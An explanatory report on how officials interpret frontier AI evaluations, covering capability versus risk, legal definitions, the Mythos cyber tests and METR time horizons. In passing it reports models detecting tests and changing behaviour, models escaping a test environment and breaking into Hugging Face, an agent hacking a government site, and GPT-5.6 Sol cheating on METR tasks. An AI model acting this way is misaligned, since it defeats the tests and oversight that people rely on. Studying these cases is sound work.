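# How policymakers interpret technical risk and capability terms in frontier AI evaluations

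## What an evaluation report contains and how it reaches policymakers

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of what one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these tests, as do specialist nonprofits and a few government bodies. Legislators, ministers, regulators and their advisers read the resulting reports, or summaries of them, when they decide whether to regulate a developer, fund a testing body or warn the public.

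Words such as "risk", "capability" and "uplift" have narrower meanings in these reports than in a parliamentary debate, so even a careful reader can draw a conclusion that the testers did not. Few researchers have directly studied how officials read AI evaluations. Much of the evidence on how such readers go wrong comes from intelligence analysis, climate science, public health and nuclear safety, which have longer records.

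Even "evaluation" has two meanings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in general risk management standards, "risk evaluation" is the stage at which an organisation compares a risk with criteria it set earlier and decides whether to accept it. AI developers use the word for the test alone. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, defines an evaluation as a structured test in some domain and an "assessment" as a set of evaluations plus the analysis of their results. An official who learned the word from the risk standards could hear "we have completed our evaluation" as "we have judged the risk acceptable", when the developer has said only that the tests were run.

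### Three kinds of test

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes three kinds of test. A capability test shows whether a model can do something at all. Evaluators might give it a copy of a program with a known security flaw and see whether it can break in. A propensity test measures how often a model behaves in a certain way when it is able to. Evaluators might give an AI agent (a model that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision) a routine job such as booking a flight, and count the runs in which it does something nobody asked for. In a safeguard test, evaluators act as attackers. They ask the public version of a model for instructions that it should refuse, then reword the request to see whether it still refuses.

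None of these results can substitute for another. A model may break into the program when told to but never do so unprompted. One that refuses all dangerous questions may still be able to answer them if someone finds a way around its refusals.

The results of all three may not be informative outside the test settings. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure they are. Propensity tests have an additional problem because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may change their behaviour as a result.

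Capability results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. If a model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous compound, testers learn about its safeguards but not whether it knows the chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to separate refusals from real limits. It also advises asking the same thing in several ways ("How would you synthesize" a compound, then "What is the procedure to create" it), because phrasing can change the score. Tools, repeated attempts and extra training also affect it. For example, a hypothetical model might solve 20 of 100 tasks with one attempt and no tools, but 45 with ten attempts and a computer to run code on. A report that gives only the first score would be accurate, but its readers would underestimate what a determined user could get from the model.

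If a model completes a task under fair conditions, it can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with the effort they made.

The time available limits how thoroughly evaluators can test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but that it got four and narrowed its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, states that testing often requires 20 business days or more. Rushed testing weakens a reassuring result far more than an alarming one.

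### The documents and who writes them

Officials meet test results in five main kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | What decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer, ahead of the tests | Which capabilities will oblige the developer to add safeguards or stop |
| System card | The developer, on releasing a model | Explains a release that the developer has already decided on |
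| Risk report | The developer | Whether the harm that remains likely, with safeguards in place, is acceptable |
| Institute evaluation | A government testing body | What a developer should fix, and what ministers should prepare for |
| Safety case | Usually the developer, for a reviewer to challenge | Whether a system is safe enough for a stated use |

System cards are the evaluation reports that journalists and legislative staff are most likely to read, and their contents vary a good deal. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what such reports include, and developers sometimes give few details of how they reached their results. Ziosi and colleagues also call the adoption of model and system cards uneven. When a report does not mention a test condition, the developer may have left it out of the report, or nobody may have controlled for it, and readers often cannot tell which.

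According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to specify capabilities that would bring intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy a biological weapon. Some companies prescribe in advance the safeguards required when a model reaches such a threshold, while others assess the model again with safeguards in place and base their decision on the result. The same statement that a model has reached a threshold can therefore commit two companies to different actions.

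A report always needs an argument to get from its scores to its conclusion, and the forum describes three common ones. A developer may compare the new model with an older one that it already considers safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer infers that it poses no greater danger. This comparison takes little effort, but any mistake the developer made about the older model carries over to the new one. Alternatively, experts name a step at which attackers tend to get stuck, such as practical laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model gets novices past it. The conclusion then depends on whether the experts chose the right step. The most direct approach is to simulate a long stretch of the attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it. A sentence like "the model does not significantly increase biological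 risk" could rest on any of these arguments, so policymakers have good reason to ask which one the report used.

### Who tests models for governments

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies hand them over and relies on developers' goodwill. Funding is less of a concern, since the government's autumn 2026 Budget gave the institute another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK.

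Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". CAISSI is formally a division of the Commerce Department, but its chain of command is unsettled. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information, which a White House official had told in October of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report there to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By 8 November, two former officials were saying that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House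 office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

According to the same article, the centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's funding, had an acting director, and no longer published its research. The lack of published research probably matters most to a congressional aide, who without the centre's reports has to rely more on what developers choose to disclose.

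American testing is also voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to draw up a framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis for evaluating models. Article 92 of the EU's 2024 AI Act allows the Office to evaluate general-purpose models itself, and the Commission can demand access to them for that purpose. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of such models began in August 2026. Developers of the highest-risk models must also test them, though NPR notes that the Act only recommends using outside evaluators.

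### From test log to public statement

The British institute's work on cyber attacks shows how much information can be lost between a test and a headline. In tests of this kind, evaluators give a model tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and log every step it takes. The log is the most complete record of the test, but evaluators can lose information by checking only whether the final result is correct. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge mistake in the process, which a check of the booking would miss.

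Next, the evaluators turn their logs into a table of success rates. The table may leave out how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether its safeguards were on. It may also leave out results for comparison, such as those of an older model or a person doing the same task. If only a few tasks were very long, the success rates for long tasks will have a wide margin of error, which a table with one number per cell doesn't show.

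A summary then reduces the table to a sentence. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported the institute's finding that the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. That would raise growth over a year from a little under threefold to more than fivefold. This is a big change if it is real, but ITPro gave no error range to judge it by. It also left out the success rate that counted as "complete", the set of tasks, and the state of the models' safeguards.

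The finding reached the public as part of a larger warning. In the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* of 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns about AI systems that help to build their successors. Inc. Russia, a business news site that summarised the letter, reported that the directors drew on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers as well as the institute's own tests. For example, they cited Anthropic's Claude models doing the main part of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to the site, the directors acknowledged that many of their statistics came from developers' internal assessments, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

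The next day, Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee the letter's conclusion that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He included the directors' qualification, "though remain highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

News coverage then weakened the qualification further or dropped it. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, says the institute "believes, though is not certain". That phrase conveys much less doubt than "highly uncertain", because someone who is 95% sure is also not certain. The story's opening line expresses no doubt. ITPro left out the uncertainty and put "soon" in its headline, a word absent from the passage that Burnham quoted. The news site bdnews24, in *UK's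 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), turned the conclusion into a shorter quotation from Burnham himself and also left out the qualification.

In this case the official reported the finding faithfully, and parts of it were lost later. One well-documented hearing is not enough to show how often that happens, but a legislator who followed this one through the press could have come away with a stronger claim than the prime minister made.

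### Misreading, disagreement and overstatement

A misreading, as used here, is a conclusion that a reader attributes to a document but that the document does not support. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A minister who announced that the institute had found the techniques would fail would be misreading that statement, because it reports a lack of evidence that the techniques will work, not evidence that they will fail.

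Policymakers can interpret evaluation results correctly and still disagree about policy. Burnham told the committee that the world was near a dangerous tipping point and called for international guardrails. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Neither statement misreported a test result. In Congress, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants to replace the voluntary access in Trump's June order with mandatory reviews by the National Security Agency. Clearer reports would not settle this kind of dispute, because he and the order's defenders could agree on every number in every system card and still disagree about whether reviews should be mandatory.

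Policymakers sometimes read a document correctly but are misinformed because the document itself is misleading. Suppose a developer summarized a four-day outside review, cut down for lack of time, as "independent experts confirmed that the model is safe". A minister who repeated that sentence in parliament would have read it correctly, but the developer would have claimed more than the review could support. Third-party summaries can mislead in the same way. Someone who read only ITPro's article and concluded that the institute had expressed no particular doubt would have read the article fairly.

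Telling these cases apart requires knowing which document the official had. A reader can then check the official's statement against that document, and the document against the tests behind it. The second check is often harder for outsiders because the organizations that run the tests seldom share their logs.

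## Telling capability, hazard and risk apart

In an evaluation report, a capability is something a model can do under stated test conditions, whether or not it would do so in use. A hazard is a source of possible harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, for particular people in particular conditions. Bleach under the sink is a hazard in any house, but the risk of poisoning depends on whether a child lives there, whether the cupboard locks and how much the child would have to drink to be harmed.

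In everyday English, most people treat "hazard" and "risk" as synonyms, and "capable of" often suggests intent, as when a detective calls a suspect capable of murder. A minister who reads that a model "is capable of attacking a company network" could take this as a warning that it will. The testers usually mean only that the model succeeded when they told it to attack a network.

Engineers themselves use "risk" in two senses, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risks across all of an organisation's activities, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the second definition for frontier AI because it puts people's lives and safety first. The difference can matter to someone reading a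 company document, because a delayed product launch is a risk under the first definition.

### Definitions in law

Legislators have written their own versions of these terms, and some of them depart from both engineering senses.

| Law | Term | How severe | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk | Any harm, weighed by its severity | Probability of the harm, with no minimum |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | "Significant impact" on the EU market | No probability; negative effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable" |
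| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | Not part of the term |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California |

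The EU AI Act's general definition of risk, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is close to the safety engineers' definition. Its definition of "systemic risk" is further from theirs. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this standard is relative, a model could fall below it when competitors improve, while remaining just as dangerous. The definition also covers "actual" negative effects, which an engineer would call harm because they have already happened.

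According to *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, systemic risks should be understood to grow with a model's capabilities and reach. An engineer would agree if everything else stayed the same, but safeguards and defences also change, and a more capable model with much better safeguards can pose less risk than its predecessor. A European official who says that a model "presents systemic risk" may therefore be either reporting its legal class or estimating how likely it is to cause harm.

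California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum severity and covers only single incidents of three kinds, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In these incidents, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

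A minimum level of harm can exclude risks that an engineer would rank highest by expected harm. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an incident that kills 1,000 people, and another is almost certain each year to contribute to one that kills 40. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year for the first and about 40 for the second, so an engineer ranking them by expected deaths would worry more about the second. Only the first could count as a catastrophic risk in California. A hundred separate hacks costing $50 million each wouldn't count either, although together they would cost $5 billion. A cyberattack of any size probably wouldn't count if a criminal supervised the model throughout.

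The statute is vague about likelihood. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" of these outcomes, so the definition repeats the word "risk" and only the adjectives indicate how likely the outcomes must be. The law also lists exclusions, including information that anyone could find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion, which engineers' definitions of risk lack, makes the comparison with what people can already do part of the legal term.

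SB 53 uses "capability" more carefully. Large developers must explain how they set thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A company that reports reaching such a threshold is describing its model's capability, and the risk still has to be assessed. The term "critical safety incident" also needs careful reading, because three of the four kinds that developers must report require that harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a break-in at a company injured nobody and cost well under $1 billion, it could qualify only as the fourth kind.

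New York's original RAISE Act kept outcome and likelihood apart. As Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, "critical harm" was purely an outcome, and a separate clause banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of it. That was closer to the engineering approach than the current wording is. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that removed the ban and replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now begins, like California's, with "foreseeable and material risk". The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and summaries from the winter before the amendments give the wrong casualty figure for it. Illinois has also followed California, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by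 Singer, Bateman and colleagues.

Some summaries of the Californian law leave out parts of its definition of catastrophic risk. While the bill was pending, Johnson wrote in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, an article for the news site CalMatters, that the bill defined catastrophic risk as a model that "demonstrates the ability" to kill or injure 50 or more people, which describes a capability rather than a risk. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the casualty figure and expert-level weapons assistance as separate items, but the statute requires both together. A reader of that list could conclude that a model poses a catastrophic risk as soon as it can give expert help with weapons, however few people could be hurt.

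### Processed meat and the word "carcinogenic"

The best-documented confusion between hazard and risk comes from cancer research. On 26 October 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, announced that 22 experts from 10 countries had classified red meat as "probably carcinogenic to humans", or Group 2A (IARC, 2015). They classified processed meat, such as ham and hot dogs, as "carcinogenic to humans", or Group 1, which also includes tobacco and asbestos.

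IARC classifies things by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, stressed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC classification of processed meat as “carcinogenic to humans”* that the classification had nothing to do with how much the risk goes up. Scientists can be equally sure that two things cause cancer even when one causes far more deaths.

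IARC found that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, as ecancer's *IARC classifies processed meats as carcinogenic* reported. If 50 in every 1,000 people who ate no processed meat developed the disease, 59 in every 1,000 who ate 50 grams a day would. Kurt Straif, who headed the classification programme, said in the same announcement that the risk to an individual "remains small". For comparison, Cancer Research UK (2015) attributed more than a quarter of British cancer deaths to smoking.

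The group label spread more widely than the 18% figure. Reuters' *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can* (2015) placed processed meat on a list that "already includes tobacco, asbestos and diesel fumes". This is correct, but a reader who doesn't know what the list grades will probably assume that everything on it is about equally dangerous. The next day Euronews (2015) described "a gust of panic" across Europe.

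Meat producers made the opposite mistake. In Alberta Farmer Express' *Cancer ‘hazard’ not a cancer ‘risk,’ meat industry cautions* (2015), industry groups argued that the classification set out no cause-and-effect link between meat and cancer, though it did so for processed meat. In IARC's question-and-answer transcript (2015), Straif said the verdict rested mainly on strong evidence that processed meat causes colorectal cancer. Calling something a hazard leaves open how large the danger is, but the industry used the distinction between hazard and risk to suggest that there might be no danger at all.

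Critics blamed IARC's system for the confusion. A commentary on the trade site FoodNavigator, *Processed meat and cancer*, pointed out that a scheme like IARC's would put banana skins and cars in the same category, since both definitely cause accidents. The agency answered that its groups describe the strength of the evidence, and that sharing a group with tobacco doesn't make bacon as dangerous as tobacco. The World Health Organization's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) still distinguishes "hazard assessment", which the groups express, from "risk characterization", which they do not.

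The answer is correct, but I doubt it would satisfy the critics, who complained that ordinary readers can't get this from the label. WHO's page also calls Group 2A "the second highest hazard classification", which sounds a lot like a ranking by danger. But the evidence that people were confused consists of press coverage and experts' corrections, not measurements of what readers concluded, and those readers were mostly members of the public rather than officials.

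Readers can make the same mistake with capability test results. A reader learns from "the first model to complete a full network attack" or "carcinogenic to humans" that something can cause harm, but not how much harm to expect.

### From a test score to a number of attacks

A worked example shows what is missing. All the numbers in it are invented. Criminals try 200 times a year to use a certain model to break into companies. Its safeguards stop most of them, and 5% of the attempts, or 10, get through. In a simulated network, the model succeeds in 30% of its runs, so 3 of the 10 would succeed against a target like the simulation. Real companies have defenders and alarms, and only a tenth of those 3 would succeed against them. This leaves 0.3 successful attacks a year:

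200 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.3

That is about one attack every three years. If each attack cost £2 million, the expected loss would be £600,000 a year. The 30% describes only capability, while the expected loss describes risk because it includes both likelihood and severity.

| Case | Attempts a year | Pass the safeguards | Succeed in simulation | Of those, succeed against real defences | Successes a year |
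|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Capability doubles | 200 | 5% | 60% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Developer removes the safeguards | 200 | 100% | 30% | 10% | 6 |
| Capability doubles, safeguards tighten | 200 | 1% | 60% | 10% | 0.12 |

Doubling the capability doubles the number of successful attacks, while removing the safeguards multiplies it by 20 without changing the capability score. In the last row, the score doubles but the risk falls by more than half. A policymaker who followed only the score would badly misjudge the last two cases.

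The least certain number also matters more than the best-measured one. Testers can run a simulation repeatedly, but nobody can safely attack thousands of real companies to find out how many would withstand an attack. If the share of attacks that succeed against real defences could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the starting point ranges from 0.03 to 1.5 attacks a year, and running the simulation more often would barely narrow that range.

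The multiplication treats the numbers as independent, but they probably aren't. A model that gets better at attacks may attract more criminals. If the number of attempts doubled along with capability, there would be 1.2 successes a year rather than 0.6. A stronger model may also do better against real defences than the tenth assumed earlier. So although a capability score doesn't measure risk, a rise in it is a good reason to recheck the other numbers.

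### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured something like the 30% in this example when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the main test, "The Last Ones", as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

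AISI cautioned that its staff had directed the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given access to the network, but could not "say for sure" whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

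Some of the test conditions may have made the model look weaker than it is. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at the cap. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might therefore get a better result. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

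A month later these results were out of date. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, some of the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. Taken at face value, the difference corresponds to the second row of the table, with the capability doubled and the other numbers unknown. AISI gave no figure for how many people would try such attacks or get past Anthropic's safeguards, and it said its evidence didn't show how the capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

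In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The accident showed that AI models have managed such attacks on real systems as well as in simulations. It doesn't give a success rate, because that would also require knowing how many comparable targets withstood attack.

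### What officials said about Mythos

Most of the British ministers' statements hold up well. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes an open letter to business leaders of 15 April, in which Liz Kendall said AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". This claim compares Mythos's capability with that of earlier models, and the test supports it. Her warning that criminals would target ordinary companies and "go where defences are weakest" is a claim about risk. The test didn't measure what criminals will do, but its result is most informative about weakly defended targets, so it fits her advice that companies improve their basic security.

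Computer Weekly's own paraphrase was less careful, attributing to AISI a finding that "capabilities" were doubling every four months. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate was for tasks like those in one narrow set. A model that can handle a two-hour task instead of a one-hour task isn't necessarily twice as capable overall, and the number of successful attacks won't necessarily double.

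Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. He also said that it was the first to complete AISI's cyber range in full, and later added that the range simulated a "corporate network". This detail was useful because someone who heard only that Mythos had completed the range could have thought it simulated the whole country's infrastructure. He did not mention that the model failed in 7 of 10 attempts, but that is a minor omission for a claim about being first.

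The same article reported that the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority would meet to discuss the model, and that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had summoned the heads of large American banks. It quoted none of the regulators on what they thought the test had found. It is reasonable to meet about a possible danger even if its likelihood is unknown, so the meetings are not evidence that the regulators misread anything.

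Commentators also struggled with these distinctions. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, a law firm's briefing, described AISI's task as finding out whether Mythos was a real step change in capability and, if so, "where exactly is the risk". The tests could settle the first question but only part of the second, because they lacked real defences and real attackers. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, although AISI hadn't used the word in its post. The word was a fair description of the capability, since no model had finished the simulation before.

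The most alarming statement concerned a different test. Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems", and he attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. An anonymous official gave a milder account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

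Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different capabilities. If the official is right, the test established only the first, but Warner reported the second. It would be premature to call this a misreading, because the agency declined to comment, no public document settles the matter, and Warner may have accurately repeated what he was told. Even if his account is correct, a test arranged with the systems' owners doesn't measure how likely a foreign government would be to break in.

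By October Narayan was talking about risk directly. He said in LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". He cited an incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website and accessed private data. He didn't cite the Mythos tests, which couldn't have supported the claim. A real breach of a government system is better evidence for such a claim than any simulation without defenders, but one case abroad doesn't establish how likely a breach in Britain is.

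### Questions that lead from capability to risk

CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares causing harm to climbing a ladder. Some rungs are already in place, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI can add others. Whether the person reaches the top depends on which rungs are still missing. A model that explains uranium enrichment perfectly doesn't supply centrifuges, so the explanation changes little for an ordinary person, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry may benefit considerably. It therefore makes sense to ask first who would use the capability, because the claim that "the model increases the risk of nuclear proliferation" could be true only of such a state.

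The next factor is access, both to the model and to the target. Anthropic has tightly limited access to Mythos, and when Narayan commented on later AISI tests in August, he told The Indian Express that the tested versions "aren't available to the general public". Such limits reduce the number of attempts while they last. AISI expects that access to today's controlled capabilities may spread over time, so a reassuring assessment needs to state the date it applies to. In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts inside the network, so the results don't account for the protection a company gets from being good at keeping intruders out.

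Policymakers can then ask which defences the model faced and how they differ from those of the organisations they are responsible for. AISI's simulation may be quite realistic for a hospital with old software and no security staff, but it is a much poorer guide for a large bank. Policymakers can also ask whether defenders get the same capability, as CSIS recommends, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them.

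Assessing the risk a model adds also requires choosing what to compare it with. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". How much such an order could achieve depends on whether that is factually correct. Suppose, with the invented numbers from earlier, that criminals can use either a model that succeeds in 60% of simulated attacks or one that succeeds in 30%, and that the two are otherwise alike. If the stronger model were blocked, the criminals would switch to the weaker one, and successful attacks would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 a year rather than to zero.

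## Reading a headline score and its margin of error

Testers can report a single simulated attack, like AISI's, as a count of successes. When they give a model hundreds of tasks of different lengths, they usually condense the results into one number, which is often all an official sees. The best-known such number is the "time horizon" published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. If a model has a time horizon of five hours, METR predicts that it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

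METR plots these values against the models' release dates, and people have drawn very different conclusions from the chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists have cited it as proof that machines will soon do most of what skilled people can, that safety campaigners have cited it as proof of coming catastrophe, and that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. METR did not measure any of these outcomes. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

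### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than eight hours.

METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times,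 METR relies on estimates.

Next, the model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% success to near 0% as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it crosses 80%.

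A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A department that wants a model for one two-hour job may therefore find that it works every time or never, and would have to test it on that job to find out which.

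### The formula, with Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the probability of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50% for any value of b.

In December 2025, METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine b. For P to be 0.8 at 27 minutes, (27 / 289)^b has to equal 0.25, so b is about 0.585. For an eight-hour task, or 480 minutes, this gives:

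P = 1 / (1 + (480 / 289)^0.585) ≈ 0.43

With this slope, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by only a third, so a model with a horizon of under five hours would still succeed at eight-hour tasks about 43% of the time. A reader who took the horizon for a hard limit would expect the model to fail at nearly all of them.

By the same arithmetic, if the horizon h doubled to 578 minutes and b stayed the same, success at eight-hour tasks would rise from 43% to 53%, and success at 27-minute tasks from 80% to 86%. These gains are useful, but neither success rate comes close to doubling.

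The 80% figure is less dependable than it looks. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, explained that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the fitted curve. METR's data can't establish horizons at higher reliability levels. The formula would put Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but the author estimated that METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure one. An official who needs a model to be right 99 times in 100 can't learn from the chart whether it will be.

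### How wide the margins are

METR publishes each estimate with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the measurement's statistical error. To calculate it, METR redraws its list of tasks at random many times, so that some tasks appear more than once and others drop out, and fits the curve again each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. If only a few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model, losing one or two of them moves the curve a lot, so the interval is wide.

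For Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's author said they had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With the same slope, the formula gives a success rate on eight-hour tasks of 30% at the low end of the interval and 63% at the high end, so the 43% calculated earlier is much less exact than it looks.

These figures are now history. Later estimates have been higher, but most were no more precise:

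| Estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger task set, January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as reported in April 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
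| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out runs with cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

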